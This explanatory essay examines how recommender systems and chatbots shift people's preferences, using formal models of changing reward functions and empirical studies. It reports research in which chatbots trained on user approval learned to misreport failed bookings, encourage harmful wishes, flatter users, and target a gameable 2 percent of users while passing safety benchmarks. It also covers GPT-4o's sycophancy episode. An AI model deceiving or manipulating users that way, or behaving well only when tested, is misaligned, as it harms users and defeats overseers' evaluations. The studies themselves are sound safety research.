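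The experiment switched some people onto the algorithm and others off it, but nobody went through both changes, so it did not show that anyone's views changed and then failed to change back. The people who left the algorithm had been using it before the study began, and they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a desire for control. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits. But the estimates for switching on rest on only about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect.

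Even with those reservations, the finding weakens the case for treating an exit as a safeguard. A user can withdraw her agreement to the algorithmic feed with one tap, but this may not reverse the feed's effect on her opinions. The finding also undermines the chronological feed as the most convenient baseline for platform inaction, since the user may have followed the accounts in it because the algorithm showed them to her. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their audit.

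The experiment provides little evidence about user tampering. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 ranked each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement with it. This is closer to the short-sighted recommender in the simulations than to the long-run planner. Nothing in the results suggests that X's system moved people to the right because conservatives were easier to engage. The shift to the right may reflect which posts attracted engagement that summer, or the preferences of the platform's owner.

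### Other experiments and smaller effects

Studies of other platforms have mostly found smaller effects. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched off the algorithm during the 2020 US election and detected no change in political attitudes. Given the X experiment, this result is just as consistent with an influence that persists after the algorithm is switched off as with feed algorithms having little political influence, which researchers often cited it to support.

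That reply does not apply to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which added the influence instead of removing it. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is evidence against rapid conversion but little evidence about the effects of months of use.

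In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts on X for ten days during that year's presidential campaign. According to Northeastern University, people's feelings towards the opposing party cooled by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes appeared higher in the feed, and warmed by about the same amount when such posts appeared lower. Some of the feed's influence therefore seems to change with what people see, even if switching to a chronological feed is not enough to reverse it.

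All these experiments measured political opinions and feelings. The shift in the simulations is more like a change in how much someone wants to read about politics or spend her evenings online, and there is much less evidence about whether platforms cause such changes.

### Asking people how they want to change

A rule against every preference shift would also prevent changes that people welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them so that he wouldn't miss out on dishes that contain them. A penalty like the one in the 2022 simulation would discourage a recommender from helping him, because neither his initial preferences nor those he would have after seeing random content include mushrooms.

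Ashton and Franklin argue that a system can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how a change comes about. A person might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by learning about music but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

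Ashton and Franklin argue that if a recommender can predict how an item would change a user, it should get her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents in advance. A system could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether she accepts that description.

This comes much closer to informed consent than a click does, because the platform describes the change and asks permission first. But it depends on forecasts like those in the 2022 simulation, which nobody has validated on real preferences. Users would not tolerate a question before every post, so a platform would have to ask about broad kinds of change, and a user who agreed to "more politics" might not foresee how that would affect her. Meta-preferences are also not always better guides than the desires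 they concern. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish to be different should not automatically override something a person strongly wants.

The main objection is that a recommender could shift the meta-preferences too. A system that needs permission to make someone more political has an incentive to first make her want to be more political, and her "yes" would then accurately reflect her wishes. Ashton and Franklin admit this but argue that meta-preferences are more stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they do not measure how easily a recommender could change such wishes over several years, and describe that as a question for further research.

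A platform could ask a new user how she wants her preferences to change, before its system has influenced her. Like a self-binding directive, her answer would be protected from later influence, but she would lack the experience that makes such directives credible. She would also need some way to revise it as her life changed. The limits in *Constructive Alignment* do not depend on her answer, because they cap every shift in her preferences, whether or not she wants it. If she may raise the cap to learn something new, a system rewarded more for larger shifts has an incentive to persuade her to raise it.

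## A formal model: which version of a person should decide?

A cap on how far a system can shift someone's preferences does not settle whether their earlier or later judgement should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Her first instruction works like a self-binding directive, and the assistant must disobey either the earlier Alice or the present one.

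The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Suppose its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries because this satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and her assistant, though the outcome might have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues modeled such cases mathematically and compared eight rules for deciding what the system should aim at.

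### From one reward function to several

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- *S*, the set of states the world can be in
- *A*, the set of actions the system can take
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ if the system takes action *a* in state *s*
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward function, which gives that step a score.

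A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is the horizon.

In this model the reward function stands for what the person wants, and it never changes. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process replaces this single function with a family of reward functions, one *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each "cognitive state" θ in a set Θ. A cognitive state covers everything that affects the person's evaluations at a given time, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state is in effect a version of the person, or a self, and two selves can score the same step differently. The transition probabilities become *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so one action can change both the world and the person.

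The model also gives an exact definition of influence, using the inaction baseline. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing at every step. Under any policy, the person passes through a sequence of selves, and *P*(sequence | π) is the probability of each possible sequence. A policy π influences the person if

*P*(sequence | π) ≠ *P*(sequence | π₀).

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

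This definition does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting at random. If its random actions happened to change its user, the system would count as having an incentive to influence her. The definition thus covers the unintended influence that Faden and Beauchamp's account of coercion leaves out. But it also covers a good mathematics lesson, so it does not distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

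### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who has two possible selves. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his original self or leaves him there.

Original Bob scores a step of doing nothing at 10 and a step of conspiracy content at −100. Changed Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Each self applies his scores to every step, including steps where Bob would be the other self. For instance, original Bob does not want Bob to get the content even if Bob becomes a believer.

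Suppose the system runs for three steps and adds up the scores Bob would give at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, it loses 100 at the first step, when the original Bob is still scoring, and gains 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Doing nothing earns only 3 × 10 = 30, so the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The totals are different if one version of Bob scores all three steps.

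| Who does the scoring | Never influence Bob | Influence Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, which means that no policy is optimal for every self.

The rows of the table resemble different ways of obtaining consent. Scoring by the initial self is like advance consent, by the current self like ongoing consent, and by the final self like later endorsement. Another option is to give every self a veto. This comparison is an interpretation, because the model ranks outcomes and does not represent permission. A patient who lets a trainee draw her blood may still give that outcome a low score. Adding up scores also lets a large gain at one step outweigh an objection at another, which a consent constraint is supposed to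 prevent.

### Advance consent and the initial self

If Bob starts as his original self, scoring by the initial self protects him, since the system never shows him conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the same rule keeps him a believer. If he later recovered, the system would push him back into believing them and ignore his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not solve it, because if the system has kept him a believer, he may well ask to remain one.

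Developers can produce lock-in by learning a person's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them as they were at that time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who already endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. Training would reward the chatbot for encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

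The initial self can also favour a change that the later self regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each further step of it at −10. The initial Derek's standards still imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely.

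Derek's ambition deserves some weight, because he wanted to write even if it made him unhappy. But the rule ignores anything he learns by doing it. Someone who writes a self-binding directive has usually lived through the episodes it covers, whereas Derek has never lived as a poet. Carroll and colleagues also show that the rule's recommendation stays the same no matter how bad the later self's scores are.

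### Ongoing consent and the current self

A system that scores each step by the preferences the person has at that time correctly leaves Derek alone, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward" and consider it the closest match to recommender systems trained on long-run engagement.

Maximizing the objective can lead the system to influence a person even when the original and changed selves both always prefer inaction. In another example, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing the person at the first two steps and stopping at the third earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system chooses influence because the changed self scores both options higher than the original self does.

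A defender of the objective could argue that if the scores are right, the changed self is better off, and the system should bring that self about. This assumes that a point means the same to both selves and that points at different times can be added, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Both selves could also exaggerate their scores strategically. If original Bob knew that the system would run for ten steps, he could stop it from influencing him by scoring the first push below −800. Changed Bob could then raise his scores to cancel this out, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

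Actually requiring ongoing consent would protect Bob better than this sum does. Original Bob would refuse the first push, and the system could not use changed Bob's later approval to override him. The model's closest equivalent is the "myopic" objective, which covers only the present step. A system with this objective leaves original Bob alone, but it keeps a believer believing, and because ambitious Derek welcomes the first step, it encourages him to write. Asking at every step therefore protects people from changes they would refuse at the outset, but does little about changes that begin with something they want.

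### Later endorsement and the final self

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to let the final self judge. But then nothing stops a system from influencing that self's judgment. In Bob's case, the system has an incentive to do this even if it runs for only one step. Changed Bob scores the push that changed him at 100, while original Bob would score inaction at 10, and original Bob's opinion of the push doesn't count.

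Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their opinion.

In Derek's case, the optimal policy keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. This is probably because he then becomes the ambitious Derek again, who is not living as a poet and thinks highly of the time he spent as one. A system can therefore get a favourable verdict by choosing when to ask for it, as well as by changing the person's mind.

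### Removing the influence, or choosing a better judge

Three other objectives try to avoid these failures. One scores each step by the selves the person would probably have had under inaction. The 2022 recommender simulation used a similar idea in its penalty. If θₜ is the person's self at step *t*, the score for that step is

Σ *P*(θₜ = θ | π₀) × *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

where the sum covers every self θ. This allows for natural changes of mind and so reduces lock-in. It protects Bob, who would have stayed his original self, but it fails Derek for the same reason. Left alone, he would have stayed ambitious, so the system still makes him a poet.

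A stricter objective maximizes real-time reward but permits only policies under which the person goes through exactly the same sequence of selves as if the system had done nothing. This protects both men, but in most of the examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

The remaining option is for the designer to choose one self as the authority, which could be an ideal self, such as the person when fully informed, impartial and calm. But nobody can put a person into that condition to ask what they want, and choosing an authority is a moral decision that the designer cannot derive from the model. Derek's case also shows that satisfying the chosen self may require turning the person into somebody else.

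### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to require that no self regard the policy as worse than inaction. If *EU*θ(π) is the total reward that self θ expects from policy π, a policy is "unambiguously desirable" when

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ.

Here Θ includes every self the person could reach under some policy. From the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The combined rule is called ParetoUD. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide how much a point for one self is worth in points for another.

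The rule works well when the selves largely agree. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Cook-Taylor would rather be a cook and teacher-Taylor a teacher, but both of them, and the Taylor who is still undecided, think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows both careers, but it does not choose between them, so the system may pick either one for Taylor. A person who consented to help with the decision might not have consented to the system making it.

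In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Original Bob loses 110 points whenever the system replaces a step of inaction with conspiracy content, so he vetoes any policy that includes such content. Changed Bob scores three steps of inaction at −300, but he cannot veto inaction because the test compares every policy with it. The rule therefore favors inaction, which no self can veto, even though it formally treats the selves equally.

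That privilege seems right for Bob but less so for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples identical numbers, so any rule that uses only those numbers must treat them alike. It cannot both protect Bob and get Diana to exercise. One could add more information to the model, such as how each self came about, but somebody would then have to decide which origins make a self's judgement legitimate, a question the mathematics was supposed to avoid.

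The veto also becomes more restrictive as a system becomes more persuasive, because the system can turn the person into more selves, and each reachable self has a veto. Inaction always passes, but a very persuasive system would probably be allowed to do little else.

The eight objectives treat Bob and Derek as follows, assuming that Bob starts as his original self and the system runs for at least three steps.

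| Objective | Who scores the steps | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The first self | Leave alone | Make him a poet |
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The last self | Influence | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves expected under inaction | Leave alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
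| Myopic reward | The current self, one step at a time | Leave alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | A self the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only the last objective guarantees that no self will find the system worse than having no system. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. They compared only eight, so another objective might avoid both problems. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should prevail.

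### Why a shorter horizon does not solve the problem

Constantly influencing Bob earns more real-time reward than inaction only if the system runs for at least three steps. Over *H* steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200, while inaction earns 10*H*. A shorter horizon would remove the incentive for constant influence in this example, but that doesn't show that short horizons protect people in general.

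A theorem supports the first half of this reasoning. It covers a simplified case with a finite number of states, no chance events and two selves, an original θ and a changed θ′. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action, and can never change back. Let r̄(π, *s*, θ) be the long-run average reward per step under policy π, starting from state *s* and self θ, with the current self scoring each step. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*′ the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

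r̄(π, *s*′, θ′) − max r̄(σ, *s*₀, θ) > ε,

where the maximum covers every policy σ that never influences the person. Then for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

If the changed self can be given even slightly more reward per step than the original self, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Reaching the influence action takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost on the way does not grow with the horizon *H*. The gain afterwards adds up to more than ε*H* once *H* is large, so it eventually exceeds that loss, however strongly the original self objects. Bob does not quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies if the system never stops influencing him.

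The second half of the reasoning fails because some influence increases reward only in the short run. Clickbait gets a user's attention now, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers the system's later reward. A system optimized only for the next click will use clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn to addict its users, which takes more steps than showing them a misleading headline.

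There may be no safe horizon in between. In one of their constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on until it starts losing points again. Influence scores higher than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system over 5 steps or over 20 would find nothing wrong.

Engineers may also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube picked one video at a time, but it chose each to maximize predicted watch time for the whole session, which depends on what the user does afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly release such a system and retrain it on the results, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a long-run planner. They add that real platforms are messier than the proof assumes.

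### What the model assumes, and attempts to relax it

The model assumes that the designer knows every self a person could become, how each would score every action, and how actions lead from one self to another. Nobody has this knowledge. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between selves remains difficult even with perfect information. They are right about the moral problem, but ignorance adds a practical one, because a designer who cannot predict a person's later selves cannot calculate whether any of them would veto a policy.

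A newer paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption of full knowledge. It studies a person and an assistant who interact for *T* rounds and share the same reward. The person's preference can differ in every round, and the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper presents learning methods for both parties that earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as *T* grows. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

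This guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. The person may change, but the assistant can't affect how, so the guarantee doesn't cover the influence that makes Bob's case difficult. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist well has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Their proof allows those preferences to change in the most unhelpful way possible, and real people may be more predictable.

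*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a user of a film recommender. An observer has to infer her preferences from her behaviour, including early choices that do not suit her. The model usefully corrects the assumption that people always act on settled wishes, but it treats her changing choices as progress towards discovering preferences she already has. Derek's change is different because he had a real ambition before he wrote anything.

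*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) treats influence as part of the problem the robot has to solve. In one example, a self-driving car merges in front of a human driver to influence the driver's behavior. After many such encounters, the driver may change strategy and become aggressive. The car cannot observe the driver's state of mind, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as it watches. It can then plan its actions to keep the driver cautious. The method replaces the assumption of known selves with an estimate, but the designer still decides that a cautious driver is the better one to produce. Few people would object to that on a motorway, where there is wide agreement about which driver is better, but Bob and Diana have no such agreement to rely on.

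The model also needs a "do nothing" action, which is as hard to define here as it was for social media feeds. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution wherever nobody can say what inaction would be. They also acknowledge that a self can score actions but cannot directly score the change from one self to another. The model cannot represent that Diana would welcome being encouraged to become more energetic but resent being shamed into it, unless the designer treats encouragement and shaming as different actions. *Constructive Alignment* adds explicit preferences about being influenced and replaces strict inaction with a baseline system.

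The selves in these examples are all invented. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that real people's moral preferences change over time in different ways. Some participants, for instance, came to consider fewer factors in their decisions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later self has the better claim to decide, or they may have stopped trying, in which case the earlier self does. The study concludes that different kinds of change call for different approaches to alignment, so a system that always deferred to the first self, or always to the latest, would be wrong about some of its users.

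## When users approve of what misleads them

Many users tell chatbot companies whether they approve of an answer, so the companies don't have to invent a later self to ask. ChatGPT and Claude let users click a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a company can use the clicks to train its next model. A thumbs up is more deliberate than a click on a video, so it looks closer to agreement. But the user gives it after the system has acted, and she rates the answer as it appears to her, which may not match what the system did. At best, her approval is evidence that she would have agreed beforehand if she had known the facts. That evidence is weak if people also approve of answers that mislead them.

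### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn as many thumbs up as possible. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and old model by present standards, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

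The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
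| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely encouraged harm outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour was not limited to one small model.

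Approval fails as a substitute for consent for different reasons. The booking user doesn't know that the tool failed. She would presumably take back her thumbs up if she found out, so better disclosure would make her rating more reliable. The therapy user already knows that the chatbot is encouraging her to take drugs, and she approves because that is what she wants to hear, so more information about the chatbot might not change her rating.

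### Singling out 2 percent of the users

In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy setting, since many real people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they reran the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could get a good rating from them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The rest came across as independent and rated harmful replies badly.

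Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and give everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the gameable users were not described as gullible. It could apparently tell the groups apart by any consistent difference between them.

Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose the gameable 2 percent approve of a harmful reply 90 percent of the time and a sound one 30 percent of the time. The other 98 percent approve of a sound reply 70 percent of the time and a harmful one 10 percent of the time. The average approval rates are then

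- sound replies for everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 69.2 percent
- harmful replies for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6 percent
- harmful replies for the gameable users only: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 70.4 percent.

Targeting raises approval by just 1.2 points, but a system trained to maximize approval will still move towards targeting. A company that tracked only average approval would see what looked like a slight improvement in its chatbot.

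Ordinary safety tests might not alert the company either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as before training. The benchmark questions did not come from gameable users, so they did not trigger the harmful replies.

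The researchers also had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This looks like the intent that some definitions of manipulation require. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at a reply, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and training may have taught it to rationalize whatever got good ratings.

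### Two attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up as much as 75 percent of the total, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. But it scored better on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to find.

Next they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about tickets, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter mostly let these replies through because a remark about the weather is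 not obviously harmful.

Like the consent constraint in the invented example of the operation, the filter blocked one way to get a good score and left the system to find another. A user would have discovered a lie about a ticket at the airport, but a user who decides to stay at home has no reason to suspect anything and may be grateful for the advice.

### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users can show what a chatbot would learn if people rated it in a certain way, but not how many people do rate that way. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as some small minority gives such ratings. That is a fair defence of the claim that the danger exists, but the size of the danger depends on how large that minority is and how clearly its members reveal themselves to the chatbot. The conversations were also only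 one or two exchanges long. Training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the chatbot much more harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of use.

Meta has since trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, which people give to only about 1 in 1,000 messages from the company's assistant. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. They trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

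In a live test, a version of the chatbot trained with some weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them than the baseline, and a version trained with more weight on them received 28 percent more. Both scored lower on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot repeatedly signed off with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because many people use a heart to end a conversation warmly. The predictor also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

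This is much milder than encouraging people to take drugs, perhaps partly because of the separate safety reward. But it confirms that real users can approve more of a pleasant manner than of a useful answer.

A more serious failure had come to light in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company cannot say how much of the problem the ratings reward caused on its own.

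Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of GPT‑4o was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction, then began to withdraw it within days. In its first statement about the release, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so the release decision had the same weakness as the training.

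*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on people's preferences changes a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has revealed. As a remedy, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Engineers could then see which behaviour a model was exploiting and penalize it. That would help with a chatbot that seeks heart reactions, but someone would still have to decide which behaviour indicates that the user has benefited.

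### Experiments with flattering advice

None of this shows how flattery affects the person who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments on this with 1,604 people. The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

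They first measured how common flattery was. On average, the 11 AI models they tested endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average.

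In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four such quarrels. They read an AI reply that either defended their conduct or, like the forum, said they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

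Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the average rating after flattery minus the average rating after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
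| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Of the participants who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

People preferred the flattering model. In the live chat they rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. They also had more trust in its competence, honesty and good intentions. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

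The experiments compare flattery with outright condemnation and have no group that received a neutral reply, which is an important gap. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Some of the difference in people's opinion of themselves may therefore come from criticism lowering it rather than flattery raising it, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking being condemned by a machine.

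The live chat experiment shows that randomly assigning people to a flattering or critical model changed what they thought of their own conduct, and that they did not notice. Participants described the model as objective or fair about as often whichever version they had talked to. The experiment cannot show that the flattered participants were the ones who ended up with false beliefs, because nobody had established who was in the wrong and the critical model condemned people whatever they had done.

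This result is the strongest evidence against treating approval as a substitute for consent. People ask for an outside opinion to check their own, but participants who got flattery instead were happier with it. They gave their ratings before the researchers told them that the model's stance had been fixed in advance. Their approval has the same defect as the final self's verdict in the formal model.

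### What 1.5 million conversations contained

An experiment can show that flattery sways people, but not how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that it had misled users. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

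A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A change in behaviour or a lapsed skill is not enough on its own. For example, a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered under this definition.

A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it. A doctor's authority over a patient has this potential even if the doctor never misuses it. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level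 of a human's.

| What may be distorted | A severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the model | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

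Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual distortion. About 1 conversation in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs of an action that did not fit the user's values. Some people came to believe they were under coordinated surveillance, and ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. The researchers found no clear case of distorted values in this sample, but that may only be because such a change is hard to see in a single conversation.

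### Why approval fell for some distortions and not for others

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. The pattern held across topics, so it is not simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

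Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had made a value judgement or taken an action that was not their own, but it stayed above average for users who had adopted false beliefs.

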